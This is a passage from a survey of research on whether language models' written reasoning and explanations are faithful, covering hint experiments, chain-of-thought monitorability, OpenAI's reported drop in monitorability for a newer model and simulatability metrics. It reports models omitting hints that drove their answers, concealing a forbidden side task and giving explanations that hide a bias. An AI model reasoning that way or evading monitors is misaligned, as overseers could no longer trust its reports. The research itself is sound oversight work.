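The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to a forum essay, *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

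Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They used six hints:

- the user's own guess at the answer
- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a black square next to the chosen option in a series of worked examples
- metadata containing an answer key
- leaked code for grading the answer
- a message offering the answer after "unauthorized access"

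*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) says they found that models revealed the hint in only 1–20% of cases. The rate depends heavily on the type of hint. According to METR, Anthropic reported a rate of 60% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the hint imitated somebody's opinion and 0% when it imitated leaked grading code. METR also found that such rates depended on small details of how the prompt presented the hint, so neither figure is a stable property of the model.

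Later measurements are mostly higher, though they used different models, questions and judges. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% and the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. The paper also found that many models failed to mention a misleading hint when they kept their original answer, and it treats this as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too strict, because a hint that didn't change the answer may have had no influence to report.

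*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication from Redwood Research, tested thirty models with Chen and colleagues' six hints. Anthropic had written in its system cards that the test was uninformative for newer Claude models because they rarely used the hints any more. In the replication, every Claude model still followed some of the hints. Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed the black-square hint to a wrong answer on 24% of eligible questions.

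The replication counted an explanation as faithful if it mentioned the hint and relied on it to reach the answer. By that measure, all thirty models were more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. When only mentions were counted, the median gap was about 21 points. Some of the gap arises because a model that switches to the right answer may have solved the question itself rather than followed the hint. The researcher therefore removed every question that a model had answered correctly at least once without a hint, about 41% of them. This reduced the 34-point median gap to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a gap. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers found a larger gap when they gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

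On this test, OpenAI's GPT-5 fairly often mentioned the hints it followed. The later GPT-5.6 models rarely did, although they followed wrong hints more often than most models. OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so in some cases the model may have mentioned the hint and the summary left it out.

The replication's results also depend heavily on the judge, another language model that reads each explanation and decides whether it is faithful. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a question of contract law at length, chose option B, and added that the metadata gave the answer as B, "so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus judged this explanation faithful, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged it unfaithful because the legal analysis would have led to B without the metadata. Overall, though, Opus 4.8 rated R1's explanations as far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported, while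 Claude 3 Opus's ratings came close to their figure. Nobody knows which judge is right. R1 also followed wrong hints much less often than in the original experiment, and the replication does not explain why. Its author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

A model might behave differently when nobody plants a hint to mislead it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models again did better than others, but were not entirely faithful.

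### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the explanation, instead of the question as in the hint experiment, and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then had the model answer from the altered text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer when their reasoning was cut short or contained an inserted error. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a newer experiment in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer once the model was 70–85% of the way through its reasoning.

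An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though. Deleting one of the bank's two records of missed payments did not change the refusal score, because the other record remained. Similarly, if a model settled on its decision before it started writing and then wrote down its real reasons, deleting that text would not change its answer.

Tutek and colleagues (2025) designed a test that avoids this problem by changing the model's weights instead of the text. Suppose the model refuses an applicant and one step of its reasoning is "People on short-term contracts default more often". The tester trains the model further to make it less likely to produce that step, with a penalty that keeps its other behaviour nearly unchanged. She then asks for a decision without written reasoning. If the model no longer refuses, the decision was probably based partly on what the step expressed, whether or not the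 model needed to write it down. The method works only if the model originally gave the same answer with and without written reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared these approaches on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first ran the hint experiment with three kinds of hint. When a model switched its answer, its reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time, for every model, kind of hint and dataset. They then applied two other tests to the explanations that had left out the hint.

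One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. A separate benchmark by the same researchers had found that a single filler gives more reliable results than a repeated one. With the professor hint, about 20–40% of the failed explanations from Llama 3.2 3B passed this test, but the rates for the other two models were mostly below 20%. Under Tutek and colleagues' test, at least half of the explanations that could be examined passed for Llama 3.2 3B. The larger Llama 3 8B did about as well, with two exceptions, and Gemma 3 4B did worse throughout.

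Tutek and colleagues' test is lenient because an explanation passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. A ten-step explanation has ten chances to pass, and it could pass even if nine of the steps had no effect on the answer.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the hint experiment does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A network does a great deal of computation in parallel, and a few sentences have to leave most of it out. An explanation that omits the hint may be accurate about everything it includes, and might still help someone predict the model's answers.

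Whether the omission matters depends on what the explanation claims, a question Shanklin and colleagues raised about faithfulness scores in general. The bank's model might write that the applicant has a short-term contract and two missed payments. If the explanation claims only that these facts counted against her, it can be faithful without mentioning the manager. But she will probably read it as the reason the bank refused her rather than approving her. That reading is false, because the model approved her application with the same facts when the manager's line was absent. The experiment selects only cases in which the hint seems to have changed the answer, so if an explanation is meant to say why the model gave one answer rather than the other, omitting the hint is more serious than omitting one influence among many.

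Zaman and Srivastava also offer an experiment in support of their view. If explanations leave out the hint for lack of space, they reason, then more attempts should produce more mentions. They drew 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ responses that switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses mentions it is

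$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, this rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With the metadata and black-square hints, it hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness and the flat curves as evidence of genuine unfaithfulness.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If every response had a fixed 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 89%, without any response being more complete than the others. The curve stays flat only if the model almost never mentions the hint. So the measure separates hints that a model sometimes mentions from hints it almost never does, but does little to explain the difference. It also pools 16 responses, while an applicant gets only one letter from the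 bank.

Their third argument is that written reasoning can carry some of a hint's influence on the answer even when it never mentions the hint. They found this using causal mediation analysis, which splits the hint's effect into a part that passes through the written reasoning and a part that bypasses it. For example, the manager's line might lead the model to dwell on the applicant's missed payments, which might then lead to the refusal. This counts against the idea that the model writes the text purely to justify a decision it has already made. But the applicant would still see a case built on her missed payments, with no mention of the manager.

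### Reasoning the model has to write down

METR makes a different objection. It accepts that models leave things out, but argues that a chain of thought can still be highly informative, especially when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. The hints in Anthropic's experiments were so simple that the models could use them without writing out any steps, so there was no particular reason for the hints to appear in the text.

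METR's researchers therefore made the hints harder. They replaced multiple-choice questions with 199 difficult mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical. For each model, they removed every problem it solved in any of ten attempts. They wrote 131 hints, some of which gave the answer outright while others required arithmetic or solving a small puzzle. To find out which hints needed written reasoning, they asked each model to state the hint's answer immediately. They classed a hint as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the correct number a probability of 1% or less.

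They also used two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. If the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23, the explanation fails the strict standard but meets the relaxed one.

The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues. METR examined 21,272 responses to clues that required a chain of thought and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. This supports METR's argument well, although the result depends heavily on the relaxed standard. The dream in the example is a false account of where the calculation came from. It would mislead anyone who took it literally, but not someone who only needed to know that the model had not solved the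 original problem.

METR tested that use directly. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clue was trivial and the solver often failed to mention it.

These rates may not carry over to real use. The prompt in which METR told the solvers to use the clues was rather unnatural, which probably made their reasoning easier to recognise. The responses without clues also came from different prompts and easier problems, so the detector may have responded to those differences. Even if the rates did carry over, many of the detector's flags could be false. If 100 of 10,000 responses used a clue, the detector would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 376 others, so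 only about one flag in five would be correct.

METR also cautions that some behaviour may leave no trace in the reasoning, because a model needs no written steps to answer a question the way the user would like, or to take a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV. Marking a loan applicant down for her postcode is just as simple. The argument is therefore more reassuring about elaborate plans, such as sabotage, than about the faults a lending auditor is most likely to look for.

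### Measuring monitorability

METR's detector measures what researchers now call monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect particular properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning or actions. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) split monitorability into legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They had a language model rate both, and several leading models scored highly. But neither rating would necessarily reveal a hidden influence. A complete and readable argument for refusing the applicant would score well on both even if the model had refused her because of the manager's line.

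The tests that OpenAI uses, from Guan and colleagues (2025), compare the monitor's judgement with a known answer. Some are versions of the hint experiment, in which the monitor has to say whether an added hint influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took on a problem with only a few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is

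$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

where sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor catches and specificity is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

The hint tests can only use questions on which the hint has an effect. If a tester picks those questions and computes the score from the same responses, she will favour questions on which the hint seemed to matter by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore draws 30 responses to each question with the hint and 30 without, and uses separate responses for selecting questions and for scoring.

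Even a carefully computed score does not show how many of the switches caused by the hint the monitor caught. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) works out limits on what can be inferred. In the bank's experiment, 32 of the 40 switches were due to the manager's line and eight to chance, but nobody can tell which are which. If the monitor flags 30 of the 40, it may have caught anywhere from 22 to 30 of the 32.

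### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the new model's chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol served as the monitor and saw either only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything. OpenAI plotted the scores against the length of the reasoning, because longer reasoning generally gives a monitor more information.

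Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, whether the monitor was given only the chain of thought or everything. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence the monitor needs. Astra's chain of thought was also empty or nearly empty more often. The gap largely closed in several tests when both models wrote at length, but it did not in two others. One of those two used health questions with a patient's opinion added as the hint. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", the same failure Turpin and colleagues had found three years earlier.

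A model can score higher on monitorability without being more open. When the monitor saw only actions and final answers, Astra scored higher than Sol. Some of this was a real improvement. On the same health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often, so a user who read only the answer was better informed than before. But in another test, Astra scored higher only because it was worse at concealing a forbidden side task, and OpenAI points out that it was no less inclined to conceal it.

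Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, had alarmed some outside experts. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, but they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

According to the system card, Astra could also do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning, including tasks that called for an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks a model can manage without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra without reasoning, but the result matters for METR's argument because METR's near-perfect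 results were for clues that the models of 2025 could not use without writing. A more capable model could use some of those clues without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

OpenAI says that if monitorability keeps falling like this, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the system card, calls for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning. The company released Astra anyway because, in its other tests, the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. Some of that evidence also comes from a monitor, which flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. If Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect, missed cases could explain part of that drop, although OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive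 actions are usually visible without the reasoning.

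## Can people or other models predict the system better with its explanation?

Someone who understands why the bank's model refuses people should be able to predict whom it will refuse next. Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, and researchers usually measure it with and without an explanation. The difference is the gain in transparency on one specific task. Unlike a known-answer test, this method doesn't require knowing the model's true reasons, because the tester can run the model to check each prediction. It can also compare explanations in different formats, such as a bar chart and a paragraph of prose, on the same scale.

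### Two prediction tasks and their controls

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two versions of the task. In forward simulation, an auditor reads an application and predicts what the model will decide. In counterfactual simulation, she also reads the model's decision and an explanation of it, then predicts what the model would decide if the application were different, for example if the applicant had missed no payments.

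Both tasks are easy to set up badly. In the original version of forward simulation, the auditor sees an explanation of the decision she has to predict. LIME's output includes the model's predicted probability, so she could read off the answer without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, list three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases they had seen explained. In their own forward test, Hase and Bansal explained some cases and tested people on others. In their counterfactual test, they explained the model's decision on the original input and asked about an altered one.

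Hase and Bansal also controlled for what people learn without explanations. An auditor who studies 16 past decisions with explanations will learn something about the model from the decisions alone, so the fair comparison is with an auditor who sees the same 16 decisions without explanations. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had made this comparison.

Another problem is that people can predict a good model without thinking about it. If the model is right 85% of the time, someone who always gives the right answer will score 85%. Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, so this strategy scores only 50%. They also required an answer to every question. If people can skip cases, a method that gives a precise rule for only a few applicants looks better than it is.

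### Formulas that people can read

The simplest explanation of a short enough model is the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how much it helps to show people the model. They ran experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The model predicted apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood using linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

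The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups saw a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two saw a model that used eight features. Within each pair, one group saw the model's formula and the other saw only its predictions. All four groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions. After ten practice apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for new ones. The fifth group had no model and served as a baseline for price estimates.

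People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most closely. The gap between them and the other three groups was about 12 times its standard error, and about 10 times in a repeat with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole United States. Chance is very unlikely to explain gaps that large. The real difference may be larger, because everyone saw the model's prediction after each guess, which gave the groups without a formula a chance to catch up.

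People who saw the eight-feature formula made worse guesses than any other group, including people who saw no formula. Yet the formula described the model completely and exactly, and anyone could have put its rounded numbers into a calculator. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. They had not registered this comparison in advance, but the result was the same in both experiments.

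In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants either to run a simple model on an input themselves or to work out its prediction after a small change to the input. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose.

Readable formulas can therefore make a model much easier to predict, at least when they are very short. Even then, the people who could best predict the apartment model were no better than others at deciding when to follow it.

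### Explanations of models too complicated to read

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of neural networks, which people can't run by hand. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took the test twice with different material, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

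They compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule under which the model very probably gives the same answer, such as "the review contains the word 'bittersweet'". A prototype is the stored example that the model treats as most similar to the input. A decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits that changes the model's answer. The composite explanation combined all of these. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed when they received the explanations, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns and the last two split the same answers in different ways.

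| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

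People averaged 62.7% on the reviews and 70.7% on the census records before they saw explanations. Only two of the 20 changes are clearly above zero: LIME on census records, and prototypes in counterfactual simulation. With 20 comparisons, we would expect one to look this clear by chance, so both results need repeating. But the margins are so wide that most of the other methods could have a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

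No group answered the questions a second time without explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Practice probably didn't account for much, because people also answered the same questions twice in the forward test, where the average change was close to zero.

An accurate explanation may not help people predict what a system will do with a changed input. In one failure, the network rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The test then replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes. The anchor meant roughly that "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive rating, so it gave people no information about a sentence without that word.

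Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. LIME and the composite had the highest average ratings on both datasets, although the composite didn't clearly help anyone. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest relationship is therefore possible, but a developer who picked explanations by their ratings would have little reason to expect better predictions.

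*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested feature attributions in a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people and three realistic scenarios. It also found that how much each method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios. The paper concluded that improving the scores of existing attribution methods would not be enough, and that people also need explanations that supply a different kind of information.

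### People reading a language model's explanations

A written explanation from a language model might be easier to use than a chart. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested explanations from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with 28 volunteers. The material came from yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each volunteer saw a question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

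The accuracy of people's predictions rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. With about 700 answers in each round, the margin of error is roughly five points either way if the answers are independent, so the true effect could be zero. The explanations raised people's average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The explanation's effect also depended on how the researchers changed the question. When they added relevant facts, people's accuracy rose from 76% without the explanation to 82% with it. When they reversed an assumption, accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. For follow-up questions written by language models, the explanation changed accuracy by −2, 0 and +1 percentage points.

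The volunteers' comments help to explain the mixed results. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One volunteer read that programmes like the National School Lunch Program serve eligible students, and inferred that GPT-4 would not say that all students were guaranteed lunch. But a persuasive detail could lead people away from a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this as a sign of how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

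Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models, which improved far more than the people did. The weaker model gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, whereas the volunteers saw only GPT-4's, so the comparison isn't exact. Part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to guess, because the two models first had to decide whether they could infer the answer at all. On one set of questions, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, less than random guessing would score on yes/no questions, which suggests that a refusal to guess counted as an error.

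On the questions that people had answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Random guesses would match about half the time. The paper concludes that explanations help both people and language models, but its evidence is much stronger for language models, which seem to be poor substitutes for people on this task.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

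Researchers keep using language models as predictors because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Mayne, Kang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026). They wanted an alternative to the hint experiment, which gives no information about a model that ignores the hints, and chose a test they expect to keep working as models improve.

First, a language model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the first model will answer the new one. It then makes the prediction again with the explanation in view. Finally, the researchers give the new question to the first model to see which predictions were right. They define Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) as

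$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with exp}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without exp}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without exp}}}$$

where each "Acc" is the share of correct predictions, averaged over several predictors. The numerator is the ordinary gain, and the denominator is the largest gain that was possible.

Suppose the predictor reads one of the bank's refusals and predicts the decisions on 100 similar applications. It gets 80 right without the explanation and 86 right with it, so

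$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.86 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.30$$

The explanation removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. A predictor that improved from 60 to 72 would also score 0.30, although its gain in percentage points was twice as large. The normalization helps in comparing easy tests with hard ones, but it also magnifies small differences when the predictor is already good. An improvement from 98 to 99 gives an NSG of 0.50, all from a single application. Mayne and colleagues warn that the score becomes noisier as the denominator shrinks.

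The choice of new questions matters as much as the formula. Mayne and colleagues mention an earlier test in which a model explained that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The follow-up question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, someone has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, and the explanation didn't include that. Randomly edited questions have a different problem, because they may describe patients who could not exist.

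Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by taking the new questions from real records. They used seven datasets, on subjects including heart disease, diabetes, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each new question differed from the original in at most two features. They tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five models, some of them also among the 18, served as predictors.

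On average, explanations from each of the 18 models improved predictions. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models, corresponding to gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Averaged over the models, NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations made no measurable difference to predictions or made them worse. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

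Even a perfect explanation often can't score 100%, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible NSG for two models by running each question many times. NSG was 35.6% for Qwen3-32B, with an estimated maximum of 77.8%, and 34.9% for Gemma 3 27B, with an estimated maximum of 91.0%. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall from 100%, but less than half of it for either model.

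The average also doesn't show that some explanations are seriously misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

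This looks like a hidden bias, which was not the usual pattern. In the income dataset, explanations were misleading more often when the new question changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

### A model's own explanation and another model's

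A predictor might do better with any sensible explanation, even one that came from a different model. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another model, which belonged to a different family but had given the same answer. The replacement model had no information about how the first model had reached its answer, so its explanation was a guess based on the question and the answer.

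| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Models' own explanations were better for every model family, and the intervals all exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma models wrote no such reasoning and still had an advantage. The researchers take this as evidence of introspection.

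The advantage is real but small, since another model's guess provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require access to what happened inside the model that answered. Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from an explanation computed from the input and output alone, so the predictors were evidently far from ideal. The guess probably helped them by showing which facts would affect a sensible model's answer.

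The remaining few points don't have to come from introspection either. Two models that agree about one patient may disagree about the next, because one gives more weight to age and the other to chest pain. If each is asked why somebody might diagnose heart disease, it will tend to name the factors that most influence its own diagnoses. A model's explanation could then predict its behaviour better than another model's explanation would, even if the model had observed nothing about its own computation. A useful comparison would be an explanation from an untouched copy of the model that is shown only the question and the answer.

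*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) reports a similar overlap between models. Hong and Roth gave three small language models encyclopedia passages with questions about them, and asked GPT-5-mini to predict each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Showing GPT-5-mini Llama 3's chain of thought raised its rate of exact predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama 3's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from reasoning about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

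One example shows this. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the chain of thought, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this chain of thought, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer, whereas without it GPT-5-mini had predicted a date. The chain of thought supplied a fact about the passage that GPT-5-mini should have been able to find on its own.

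### Which form of explanation helps a language model

The June paper also compared several forms of explanation on the same 1,204 pairs of questions. Some explanations came from a feature attribution method that finds the parts of a passage that most influence the answer. The researchers inserted these parts into a fixed sentence or had a language model rewrite them as fluent prose. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

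| What GPT-5-mini saw | Gain in exact predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution results rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A stiff template that quoted the right sentence was much more useful than fluent rewriting. Single words were useless, perhaps because a word without its sentence doesn't show how the model interpreted it. This matches LIME's weak results on film reviews, where it also showed people single words.

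The chain of thought did far better here than an explanation written afterwards, but the January paper found almost no difference between the two. Its weaker judge gained 30.2 points from chains of thought and 31.5 from explanations written afterwards. The two papers used different questions and mostly different models, so either result should be tested before it is applied to a new setting.

Hong and Roth also trained small "student" models to imitate each of the three models, some with explanations in their training material and some without, and then tested them on new questions with no explanations. Only chains of thought consistently made the students better imitators. The students couldn't copy answers from explanations during the test, so this is better evidence that chains of thought contain useful information. But the students may have learned mostly about answering questions, and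 only partly about the model they were imitating.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A language model often knows enough to do the original task without help, so its predictions can be a poor test of the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). Their simulators, language models standing in for people, predicted how a text classifier would sort short texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. Depending on the condition, the simulators saw examples of the classifier's decisions, explanations of those decisions, both or neither.

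Poché and colleagues used the same safeguard as Hase and Bansal, ensuring that the classifier was wrong on half the test texts. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. But on several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names. To score that high, a simulator must match more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches all of its correct answers. The simulators and the classifier had apparently learned to make many of the same mistakes, so the safeguard was less effective than it would be with a person who knew all the right answers.

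Adding explanations changed few predictions. With the main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, concept explanations and feature attributions gave statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between settings. Two other simulators behaved similarly, while a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally worsened its score.

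A nonsensical explanation could score as well as a good one. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", which it marked as evidence against that class. Another method used "D.D.S." and "teeth". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

An earlier version of the test tried to prevent this by hiding the class names. The simulator saw "Class_0" instead of "surgeon", so it had to learn what the label meant from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation method can then score well just by revealing the class names. They invented a method that gives only the name of the predicted class, and it beat every real method they tried, because knowing that "Class_0" means "surgeon" is enough to solve the task. Removing the word "surgeon" from explanations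 would not be enough, since "operating theatre" would also reveal the class.

These results don't rule out that the simulators used the explanations. The explanations made a clearer difference on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. A small gain on an easy task could mean either that the explanation is bad or that the simulator could predict well without it. Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases in which the model is wrong, and always including the class-name method as a baseline that a real explanation has to beat.

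NSG avoids part of the problem because it subtracts what the predictor can do without the explanation, so a predictor that solves the task itself will make the explanation look less useful. But NSG can be inflated in the same way as the gain of the auditor who didn't know the bank's refusal rate. The predictor has seen only one of the model's answers, so an explanation that mentions a strict standard for diagnosing heart disease could help just by suggesting that the model rarely says yes. The participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test had already studied 16 of the model's outputs, so their baseline was harder to beat. Mayne and colleagues report that their conclusion held with other baselines.

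### A fluent explanation of the wrong case

If an explanation helps because of its content, an explanation of a different case should help less. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this in May, with language models in place of people. A conventional model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP values into short written explanations. In an earlier study, explanations of this kind had scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

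The same two language models then estimated the likely size of the forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. Every prompt included the input, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's general error statistics. Some prompts also included the written explanation for that week, and others included a placebo, which was a fluent explanation written for a different week.

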